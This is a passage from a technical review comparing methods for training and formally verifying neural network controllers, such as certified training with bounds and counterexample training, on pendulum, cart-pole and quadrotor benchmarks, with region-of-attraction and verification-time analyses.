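has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. J is the Jacobian of the closed loop, meaning the matrix of derivatives of ẋ with respect to the state. Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion, and c is the contraction rate.

This condition avoids the difficulty that Lyapunov proofs have at the equilibrium. In the single integrator with x′ = 0.9x, the gap between two neighbouring states shrinks by a tenth per step everywhere. The margin is therefore the same at the equilibrium as elsewhere, so a verifier needs no tolerance or excluded region there.

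The form in which the condition is written matters a great deal for the bounds. Harapanahalli and colleagues build the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a network computes Θ. They then bound a matrix G for which S = G + Gᵀ. In one dimension with a = 0, S and 2G are the same quantity written in two ways:

S = 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ²

2G = 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c))

Suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 for the first form and 0 for the second. The true maximum over these ranges is 0, so rearranging the formula makes the bound exact before any training.

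Linear bound propagation gives a range for every entry of G over a box of states. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is a convex function of its entries, so it is enough to check the extreme matrices, but a 10 × 10 matrix has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a GPU can check in parallel. The loss is

L = σ(λ_max) + σ(b_max − b)

where λ_max is the resulting bound on the largest eigenvalue of G's symmetric part. The other term keeps M from growing without limit, since b_max is a bound on M's largest eigenvalue and b is its permitted value. When the loss reaches zero, the whole region is certified.

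The test system is a quadrotor with ten states. Training began on a region one hundredth of the final size in each direction, and the region grew whenever the loss reached zero. Training took 644 seconds in total. Harapanahalli and colleagues cut the region into only 100 boxes, splitting it only along the two tilt angles, whereas CT-BaB ended with 29 million boxes for a quadrotor with six states.

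The constant margin probably explains part of this difference. The task is also easier because the controller sets the rates of change of the thrust and angles without limit, whereas the Lyapunov benchmarks clamp the commands. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded commands to future work.

The paper also leaves a proof of invariance to future work. Without one, two trajectories are certain to converge only if they, and a shortest path between them, stay inside the region. For a quadrotor that follows a planned trajectory, the paper shows that convergence is certain from any starting error up to R√(a/b) if every state within a distance R of the plan lies in the region.

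Here a = 1 and b = 50, and the tilt may not exceed π/8, about 0.39 radians. R is therefore at most 0.39, and the condition covers starting errors of at most 0.056, with metres and radians weighted equally, although the region extends 10 metres to either side. The set of safe starting points may be much larger than this condition shows, but calculating it requires finding shortest paths under the learned metric, which is hard. The proven rate is also slow, since at c = 0.1 the distance takes 46 seconds to fall to one per cent of its initial value.

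In simulation, trajectories from random starting points converged to the plan even when they left the region on the way, which is more than the proof requires. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that the loose bounds may have made the controller more robust than those bounds can certify, as happened with the single integrator.

### Bounding the slope of a network

The matrix J contains the derivatives of the controller, so the verifier has to bound the slope of a network as well as its output. For a network W₂s(W₁x + d) with one hidden layer and activation function s, the Jacobian is

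W₂ diag(s′(z)) W₁, with z = W₁x + d

The verifier needs a range for each slope s′(z_j). In a deeper network, the Jacobian is a product of several such matrices that all depend on the same state. Interval multiplication ignores this dependence, which loosens the bounds at every layer.

The slopes of ReLU networks are especially hard to bound tightly. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, so over any box that contains the kink, however small, the slope's range is 0 to 1. Suppose the single integrator's controller computes −x as σ(−x) − σ(x). Its slope is −1 everywhere, but on a box around zero, bounding the slopes of the two terms separately and adding them gives a range of −2 to 0. The slope of x′ = x + 0.1u is therefore bounded by 1 instead of 0.9. Contraction requires a slope below 1, so the proof fails on every box around zero.

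Splitting the box exactly at the kink would solve the problem in one dimension. In higher dimensions, the kinks of a trained network cross the boxes at an angle, so some boxes always contain one. The kinks also hinder training, because a loss on the slope at single states has no gradient with respect to the biases in d, which determine where the slope jumps.

Smooth activation functions avoid this. For instance, the slope of tanh lies between 0.99 and 1 for inputs from −0.1 to 0.1, and the range of slopes narrows as the box shrinks.

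The condition being verified determines which networks must be smooth. In a contraction proof based on J, both the controller and the metric must be differentiable. In a continuous-time Lyapunov proof, only V is differentiated, so Wei and colleagues require V to have three continuous derivatives but the controller only to be continuous. Discrete-time Lyapunov conditions and Harapanahalli and Coogan's face condition contain no derivatives of a network.

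Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, remove the Jacobian from the contraction condition by comparing pairs of nearby states. With f as the closed loop and r as the contraction rate, they require

(f(x) − f(x + δ))ᵀ M(f(x)) (f(x) − f(x + δ)) ≤ r² δᵀM(x)δ

for every small displacement δ. This works for ReLU controllers, but the verifier now has to cover x and δ together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

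Both sides are also zero when δ = 0, at every state x. The margin therefore vanishes throughout the region, rather than at one point as in Lyapunov proofs, and separate linear bounds on the two sides can't prove the condition on a box that contains δ = 0. The paper doesn't explain how the verifier handles this. Leaving out tiny displacements would undermine the proof, because it derives the distance between far-apart states from infinitely small steps.

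Li and colleagues use PGD to find pairs that violate the condition and train the metric on them, without using bounds. They run alpha,beta-CROWN only after training. All four of their test systems have two states. For a pendulum with one of Yang and colleagues' neural controllers, Li and colleagues proved contraction on 88.6 per cent of the certified region of attraction, which took 5.8 hours. The other three systems, which have no neural controller, took between one and five minutes.

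They also advise against penalizing the metric's weights strongly, because this can push the metric towards the ordinary Euclidean distance, under which many stable systems do not contract. Penalizing a weight norm, as Yang and colleagues do to ease verification, could therefore make a contraction metric harder to find.

### Bounds that choose the training data

A control barrier function h is non-negative on a safe set, and at every state some permitted command keeps h from falling too fast. With γ as a positive constant, the condition is

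max over u: ∇h(x)·ẋ + γh(x) ≥ 0

The closer the control barrier function h is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, so the state can't cross the edge of the safe set. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) learns h as a tanh network and verifies it with branch-and-bound.

They bound h, its gradient and ẋ separately and combine the ranges as if the three were independent. They propose bounding ẋ with either Taylor models, which can give guaranteed bounds, or sampling, which can't guarantee them on its own.

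A one-dimensional example shows how separate bounds loosen the result. For ẋ = −x, h = 1 − x² and γ = 1, the left side of the condition is 1 + x², which is at least 1. On the box from −1 to 1, the gradient lies between −2 and 2, ẋ between −1 and 1, and h between 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives a lower bound of −2. Splitting the box at zero raises the bound to 0 on both halves, which is enough to prove the condition.

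Wang and colleagues run this verifier during training. It splits each box until it can prove the condition or the box reaches a minimum size. They add states from the unproved boxes to the training set but still compute the loss at individual states, so no gradient passes through the bounds.

This makes the method closer to counterexample training than to CT-BaB. If a box fails because the network violates the condition there, the new states help correct the violation. If the condition holds and only the bound is loose, the new states make h more accurate in that box, but the loss does not reward a tighter bound.

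Wang and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a 2D navigation task. They report a larger safe set than earlier neural barrier functions achieved.

### Did anyone train without the bounds?

The table lists how each work uses bounds and what its comparisons vary.

| Work | Guarantee | States | Bounds during training | What the comparison varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | invariance | 3, and 8 to 56 | in the loss | the whole method |
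| Harapanahalli and colleagues | contraction | 10 | in the loss | no comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | barrier function | 2 for the pendulum | to choose training states | verifier in the training loop or not |
| Li and colleagues | contraction | 2 | none | learned or constant metric |
| Huang and colleagues | invariance | 3 | none | choice of training samples |

Neither of the works with bounds in the loss includes a comparison with the same training without them. The closest to a controlled comparison is in Wang's master's thesis, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which compares networks trained with and without the verifier in the loop. That comparison tests the choice of training states, so it can't show whether gradients through a bound help.

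Huang and colleagues' segway experiments show how much training without bounds can achieve. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that stayed in the set when an adversary chose the starting states and physical parameters. Robust invariance means invariance under all parameter errors of up to 2 per cent.

| Training | Stayed in the set | Invariance proved | Robust invariance proved |
|---|---|---|---|
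| Uniform samples | 52.6% | no | no |
| Samples concentrated on the boundary | 68.9% | yes | no |
| Adversarial parameters | 97.8% | yes | no |
| Both | 100% | yes | yes |

Well-chosen samples were therefore enough for a robust proof with three states, without bounds in the loss. Covering the boundary with small boxes becomes impractical with ten states, let alone 56, so a controller for such a system has to be verifiable with only a few large boxes. Training against the bounds is a natural way to get such a controller. A linear controller might also pass, as u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ does on the hexagon without training, but neither paper reports trying one on the platoon or the quadrotor.

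## Which approach gives the better certified controller?

Two papers compare CT-BaB with the counterexample training of Yang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, report one controller per system for each method. Li and colleagues ran both methods five times per system as baselines for their two-stage Zubov method. In both papers, CT-BaB achieves a much larger ROA for the planar quadrotor, although Li and colleagues checked their quadrotor ROAs only with a PGD search. The two papers' results for path tracking conflict, and only Shi and colleagues compare how long the controllers take to verify.

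### One controller per system

Each pair in the table lists counterexample training first and CT-BaB second. The "loaded" column gives CT-BaB's verification time when the verifier starts from the boxes made in training, and CT-BaB's totals use that time.

| System | ROA volume | Share of box | Training | Verification | Loaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 239 / 505 | 42% / 88% | 8.4 / 1.7 min | 33 / 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 / 1.7 min |
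| Pendulum, weak motor | 187 / 458 | 33% / 79% | – / 11.0 min | 25 / 12.0 s | 2.2 s | – |
| Path tracking, large limit | 18.3 / 20.8 | 51% / 58% | 12.4 / 3.3 min | 39 / 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 / 3.4 min |
| Path tracking, small limit | 10.5 / 14.0 | 29% / 39% | – / 14.9 min | 34 / 17.2 s | 3.6 s | – |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 6.26 / 12.23 | 27% / 52% | 7.3 / 11.8 min | 94 / 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 / 11.9 min |
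| Quadrotor | 3.29 / 54.39 | 0.12% / 2.0% | 8.1 min / 1.5 h | 1.1 h / 144 s | 49 s | 1.24 / 1.51 h |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ / 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0007% / 0.11% | 7.5 min / 2.0 h | 8.9 h / over 12 h | 0.8 h | 9.02 / 2.8 h |

CT-BaB has the larger ROA on all seven systems. Total times are available for both approaches on five systems. CT-BaB takes less time on three of them and more on the output-feedback pendulum and the state-feedback quadrotor. On the quadrotor, its verification is about 1.1 hours shorter, but its training is about 1.4 hours longer.

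For the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB takes less total time than counterexample training only if the verifier loads the boxes. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours, so CT-BaB's total would be more than 14 hours, compared with 9.02 hours for counterexample training.

In many dimensions, a modest increase in width produces a large increase in volume. CT-BaB's ROA for the lidar quadrotor has 164 times the volume, as would be the case if it were 1.9 times as wide in each of eight directions. For the state-feedback quadrotor, the volume ratio of 16.5 corresponds to 1.6 times the width in each of six directions.

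The share of the box can also mislead in the opposite direction. V is quadratic for both quadrotors, so the certified ROA is an ellipsoid, apart from any part that the box cuts off. In eight dimensions, an ellipsoid that touches every face of the box fills only 1.6 per cent of it. CT-BaB's ROA fills 0.11 per cent of the box, the same volume as that ellipsoid shrunk to 72 per cent of its width in every dimension. The counterexample method's ROA fills 0.0007 per cent, which corresponds to 38 per cent of the width.

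The ratio of 164 may also be imprecise, because Shi and colleagues estimate volumes by counting grid points inside the set. In eight dimensions, a grid with eight points per side has 16.8 million points, but only about 110 of them would fall inside the smaller set.

Yang's group has no models for the cart-pole or PVTOL. On the cart-pole, CT-BaB certifies a volume of 1.35, compared with 0.037 for Wu and colleagues. Its verification takes 68 seconds without loading, compared with 2.2 minutes for theirs. On PVTOL, CT-BaB trains in an hour and certifies a volume of 46.95. Verification takes 109 seconds, or 16 seconds with loading. Wu's training no longer works on PVTOL, so this result has no baseline.

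### Are the regions the same?

The shares in the table assume a tilt limit of π/2 for the state-feedback quadrotor, which is the limit Yang's group lists. The 2026 CT-BaB paper lists π, which would double the volume of the box, but this is probably a misprint. The first version of that paper, by Shi and colleagues, lists seven limits for six states, with "π, 2" where π/2 would give the right number. The two-stage paper also points to π/2, because its starting box for the quadrotor is 0.4 times the box that both earlier papers used, and its tilt limit is 0.2π. Haoyu Li co-wrote both the two-stage paper and the 2026 CT-BaB paper, so he probably knew which box the code used.

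The ROA reported for the output-feedback pendulum is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues list a box with a volume of only 2.49 for this system, but the CT-BaB paper reports an ROA of 6.26 for their controller. A certified ROA can't be larger than its box, so the 6.26 must come from another model or another box.

Yang's group also describes an output-feedback pendulum controller trained on the same box that Shi's group lists, but with a motor about four times as strong. If that controller is the baseline, its task was easier than CT-BaB's, and the comparison understates CT-BaB's advantage. If the baseline is a controller with the weaker motor and a larger box, the comparison is fair.

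### Where the 80-fold speed-up comes from

Shi and colleagues report that CT-BaB cuts verification time for the state-feedback quadrotor from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, a factor of 80. The first version of their paper lets us split this factor into three parts.

| Controller and verification | Time | Faster than the row above by |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample training | 1.1 h | – |
| CT-BaB, first version | 11.5 min | 5.7 times |
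| CT-BaB, 2026 version, from the whole region | 144 s | 4.8 times |
| CT-BaB, 2026 version, from loaded boxes | 49 s | 2.9 times |

The last factor comes from the partition that the verifier receives, so a counterexample-trained controller might share it.

The factor of 4.8 has no clear cause. Training may have improved, because the bounds proved 95.6 per cent of the training boxes in 2026, up from 88.2 per cent. But the hardware, the verifier or its settings probably changed too, because verification time also fell for the pendulum with a strong motor, from 32 to 12.4 seconds. In the first version, Shi's group attributed the time on such easy systems to launching the verifier and to low use of the GPU, so an easier proof could hardly have saved 20 seconds.

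The baseline did not benefit from such changes. Its verification times of 1.1 and 8.9 hours are those Yang and colleagues published in 2024, so apparently nobody measured them again for the 2026 comparison. The baseline's totals therefore combine these verification times with training times that Shi's group measured by running the released code.

This could change which method has the shorter total time. If verifying the counterexample-trained quadrotor were also 4.8 times faster on the newer set-up, it would take 14 minutes and the total would be 22 minutes, compared with CT-BaB's 1.51 hours. For the lidar quadrotor, the total would fall from 9.02 hours to about 2, below CT-BaB's 2.8. The speedup from the set-up alone is probably smaller, because part of the 4.8-fold difference may come from better training.

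It is also unclear what the older times cover, because Yang and colleagues call them only verification runtimes. If they include the whole bisection for ρ, a single proof took less time than the reported figure.

The factor of 5.7 is the best evidence that CT-BaB trains controllers that are easier to verify. Both runs in that comparison started from the whole region, and CT-BaB's controller had the larger ROA. The small systems showed little or no such gain in the first version. CT-BaB took 32 seconds against 33 on one pendulum and 26 against 25 on the other, and 31 against 39 and 27 against 34 on path tracking.

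The quadrotor's ROA is 54.39 in both versions of the paper, even though the training runs ended with different numbers of boxes and the ROAs of the other systems changed. The 2026 figure may therefore describe the earlier controller, in which case the ROA and the 49 seconds belong to different models.

### Does a larger region explain the timeout?

Shi and colleagues call the timeout on the lidar quadrotor reasonable because their region of attraction is 164 times as large as the one that took 8.9 hours to verify. This would be convincing if verification work grew in proportion to volume, but the single integrator example suggests that it doesn't have to.

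With V = x² and linear dynamics, the largest box that bound propagation can verify grows in proportion to its distance from the equilibrium, so the states between distances 0.01 and 0.02 need as many boxes as those between 0.5 and 1. The distance doubles 6.6 times between 0.01 and 1. Making the region 1.9 times as wide adds another 0.9 of a doubling and so needs about 14 per cent more boxes. The same holds in eight dimensions, although each doubling then needs far more boxes.

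A real quadrotor becomes harder to verify farther from equilibrium, where the sine terms in its dynamics curve more and the motors reach their limits. The extra work could be large, but the ratio of volumes doesn't show how large. The counterexample-trained controller may have been easier to verify from the whole region than CT-BaB's controller. The comparison can't rule this out, because neither group verified the two controllers at equal ROA.

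### Did the bounds cause the gains?

Both methods use the same condition and nearly the same small networks. But they differ in several ways besides the certified bounds in the loss, and some of these differences could produce a larger ROA on their own.

The two methods use different terms to enlarge the ROA. Yang's group uses candidate states based on LQR, which favour an ROA shaped like LQR's. That shape may be poor for a nonlinear system with weak motors. CT-BaB uses random states from the whole box, and a counterexample method could do the same.

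Tuning may matter as well. Shi and colleagues raised the target share as high as training allowed on each system, so their ROAs are close to the best the method achieved. A designer who runs it once with default settings may get a smaller one. Yang's group also chose settings by hand, but for an earlier method and with no CT-BaB result to beat.

Training with CT-BaB also took 11 times as long on the state-feedback quadrotor and 16 times as long on the lidar version. Longer counterexample training would not necessarily help, because the violation loss stops changing the controller once the search finds no violations. But with the extra time, one could enlarge the ROA in small steps and repair the new violations after each step.

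The starting points also differ, because the first version of CT-BaB didn't start from an LQR controller, as earlier methods did. Starting from LQR usually makes training easier, so this difference doesn't obviously favour CT-BaB, but an LQR start could also keep the final controller close to LQR.

The splitting experiment in the first version does not separate these causes, because all three variants had certified bounds in the loss. A run with the same boxes, ROA term and training time, but with the PGD term and no certified bounds in the loss, would have shown what the bounds contribute.

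Still, the bounds probably explain part of the speedup in verification. Training with them favors the properties needed for verification, and the quadrotor verified faster even without loaded boxes. The link between the bounds and the ROA is weaker. Shi and colleagues argue that slow verification limits the ROA that researchers can certify. This is plausible for the lidar quadrotor but less so for the pendulum, where verification took half a minute and Yang's group had plenty of time to try a larger set.

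### Five runs per system

A single controller per method can't show how often training fails or how much the ROA varies between runs, so Li and colleagues trained and checked each method five times with different random seeds. The systems they added to the usual benchmarks include the Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test system) and the double integrator (a mass pushed by a limited force). The table gives the average ROA volume with its spread, then the share of successful runs. It leaves out the ducted-fan aircraft and the quadrotor with 12 state variables because neither baseline has results for them.

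| System | Counterexamples | CT-BaB | Two-stage Zubov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 1.36 ± 1.57, 80% | 20.2 ± 18.3, 80% | 57.6 ± 3.4, 100% |
| Double integrator | 18.2 ± 16.2, 60% | 130.3 ± 3.9, 60% | 302.5 ± 10.7, 100% |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 70.6 ± 12.2, 100% | 487.5 ± 58.5, 80% | 2,947 ± 149, 100% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 217.3 ± 6.1, 60% | 306.3 ± 48.7, 40% | 1,169 ± 125, 100% |
| Path tracking, large limit | 24.1 ± 0.3, 100% | 15.3 ± 8.9, 60% | 122.0 ± 3.7, 100% |
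| Path tracking, small limit | 14.9 ± 0.2, 100% | 12.5 ± 6.5, 100% | 73.8 ± 12.5, 100% |
| Cart-pole | – | 0.93, 20% | 306.1 ± 54.2, 100% |
| PVTOL | – | 49.9 ± 3.9, 80% | 19,100 ± 2,300, 100% |
| Quadrotor | 2.33 ± 0.47, 100% | 44.5 ± 18.4, 80% | (6.6 ± 4.7) × 10⁶, 100% |

The averages appear to cover only successful runs, since the cart-pole figure for CT-BaB has no spread and comes from one success in five.

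On the quadrotor, CT-BaB's average ROA is 19 times as large as that of counterexample training, close to the factor of 16 reported in the CT-BaB paper. The spreads are far too small to explain the difference between the two methods.

On path tracking, the CT-BaB paper reports a larger ROA for CT-BaB under both steering limits, but in the reruns counterexample training has the larger average under both. Counterexample training's results also hardly vary, while CT-BaB's spread is more than half of its average. With so much variation, one good run could easily have produced the published advantage.

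Counterexample training also appears to have been poorly tuned in the reruns. It certified 217 for the pendulum with the weak motor but only 71 with the strong one. A strong motor can do everything a weak one can, so any controller that works with the weak motor also works with the strong one. The 71 is therefore not the method's limit, and it is less than a third of the 239 in the CT-BaB paper. Part of CT-BaB's sevenfold advantage on this system comes from a weak baseline.

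On the seven systems where both methods ran, counterexample training succeeded in 30 of 35 runs and CT-BaB in 25. That difference could be chance. CT-BaB's low success rates still matter to anyone who wants to use it, especially on the cart-pole, where it succeeded in one run of five although the CT-BaB paper reports a full proof for that system in 2.7 seconds.

Slides by Li and colleagues list a 0 per cent success rate for counterexample training on the cart-pole and for Wu's method on the quadrotor. The paper has a dash in both places, and a dash there means that the baseline doesn't cover the system and that adding it would be hard. The zeros therefore seem to stand for missing runs, and they are not evidence that counterexample training fails on the cart-pole.

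For PVTOL and the quadrotor, success means only that a strong PGD search found no violation, according to the notes to the paper's table. The rates of 100 and 80 per cent on the quadrotor are therefore weak evidence of how easily a verifier could prove the controllers stable. The paper also doesn't report verification times for the two baselines. These runs suggest that CT-BaB gives a larger ROA on the quadrotor, but they don't certify that ROA or test the claim of faster verification.

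Li's group also reran CT-BaB in 2025, before the final version of the method appeared. Later changes may have made training more reliable.

### How independent is the evidence?

The three teams overlap. Huan Zhang is an author of all three papers, Zhouxing Shi and Cho-Jui Hsieh of the first two, and Haoyu Li of the last two. People who know both methods are less likely to run them incorrectly, but no outside group has checked the comparison, and the two-stage team had no special reason to tune either baseline.

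No independent replication seems to have appeared in 2026. In a May 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues present counterexample training and certified training as alternative ways to get a verifiable controller.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) still trains on counterexamples, which it finds with PGD. It enlarges the box until the box stops growing, then uses bisection with alpha,beta-CROWN to find the largest provable threshold. Its guarantee covers disturbances, so the verifier has to bound over both the state and the disturbance. CT-BaB would have to split the disturbance ranges too, and the number of training boxes would grow with each added dimension. This may be a practical reason to prefer counterexamples, but the paper's use of them is not evidence about which method gives better controllers.

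### Counterexamples with a better start

The largest ROAs in the reruns come from the two-stage method, which uses no certified bounds in training. This comparison is less direct than the one between the two baselines, because the two-stage method works in continuous time and lets the box grow, while the baselines work in discrete time with a fixed box.

The fixed boxes explain much of the difference. For the pendulum with a strong motor, the two-stage ROA of 2,947 is five times the area of the baselines' whole box. CT-BaB already certified 88 per cent of that box in the 2026 paper, so it could not have certified much more of it. A larger box might give CT-BaB a larger ROA, but would require more training boxes.

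The verification times are more informative. Alpha,beta-CROWN verified the two-stage controllers for the pendulum and path tracking in less than four seconds each. CT-BaB's controllers took 12 to 19 seconds when verification started from the whole region and 2 to 4 seconds when it started from loaded boxes. These times are hard to compare exactly because the time models and set-ups differ, but they show that two-dimensional controllers can be quick to verify without certified training.

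The two-stage method's controller for the four-dimensional cart-pole took 2.1 hours to train and 21 hours to verify. CT-BaB's controller took 68 seconds to verify, excluding loading time, but its ROA is about 200 times smaller. In six dimensions, the two-stage method has no complete stability proofs, so its ROAs for PVTOL and the quadrotor are not certified and are not comparable with CT-BaB's certified ones.

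### Which method to choose

The evidence for certified training comes from the quadrotors. Both papers report a larger ROA for CT-BaB on the state-feedback version, but only the CT-BaB paper gives formal proofs. On the lidar version, CT-BaB certified a set almost twice as wide in every direction and took less total time. It also produced the only working discrete-time proof for PVTOL. CT-BaB currently has the best evidence for designers who need a proof in six or eight dimensions, provided that the verifier can load the training boxes.

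The case for counterexample training is strongest on small systems and where a modest ROA is enough. In the reruns, it gave larger and more consistent ROAs on path tracking. With two states, both methods finish in minutes, so the difference in speed hardly matters. If the designer can choose the box freely and continuous time is acceptable, the two-stage method certifies a far larger ROA than either baseline.

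For the state-feedback quadrotor, the better choice also depends on how many times the verifier has to run. Training one controller and checking it m times takes about 8 + 66m minutes with counterexample training and 90 + 0.8m minutes with CT-BaB, if the published times are right.

| Verifier runs | Counterexamples | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 h | 1.5 h |
| 2 | 2.3 h | 1.5 h |
| 10 | 11.1 h | 1.6 h |

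CT-BaB is therefore faster from the second run on. If the counterexample-trained controller verified 4.8 times faster on a newer set-up, CT-BaB would be faster only from the seventh run on. Seven runs are not unusual, since bisection needs that many to narrow an interval for ρ to less than one per cent of its width. The training boxes stay valid in all these runs because they cover the region for any ρ. Small changes to the physics model may also require new proofs for the same controller, and the old boxes would probably still be a good starting partition.

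If every change requires retraining, CT-BaB loses this advantage on the state-feedback quadrotor, because each new controller takes another 1.5 hours to train. With failed runs included, the average training time per usable controller rises to 1.9 hours at a success rate of 80 per cent. On the cart-pole, a run takes 49 minutes and succeeds one time in five, so each success takes about four hours of training on average. This is still much less than the 21 hours needed to verify the two-stage controller, so CT-BaB remains attractive there if a small ROA is enough.

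The two methods can be combined. CT-BaB already does this by including a PGD term in its loss. A designer could also train on counterexamples first for a few minutes, run the verifier, and add the certified loss only if the proof takes too long. Shi and colleagues propose something similar for their own method, which is to continue training on the bounds after a failed verification.

For the lidar quadrotor, such a sequence could start from the controller that took 7.5 minutes to train, then use the bounds to make it easier to verify while its ROA grows. This might take less time than CT-BaB's two hours of training, but starting from a small ROA could also make the larger one harder to reach. None of the three papers tries this combination.
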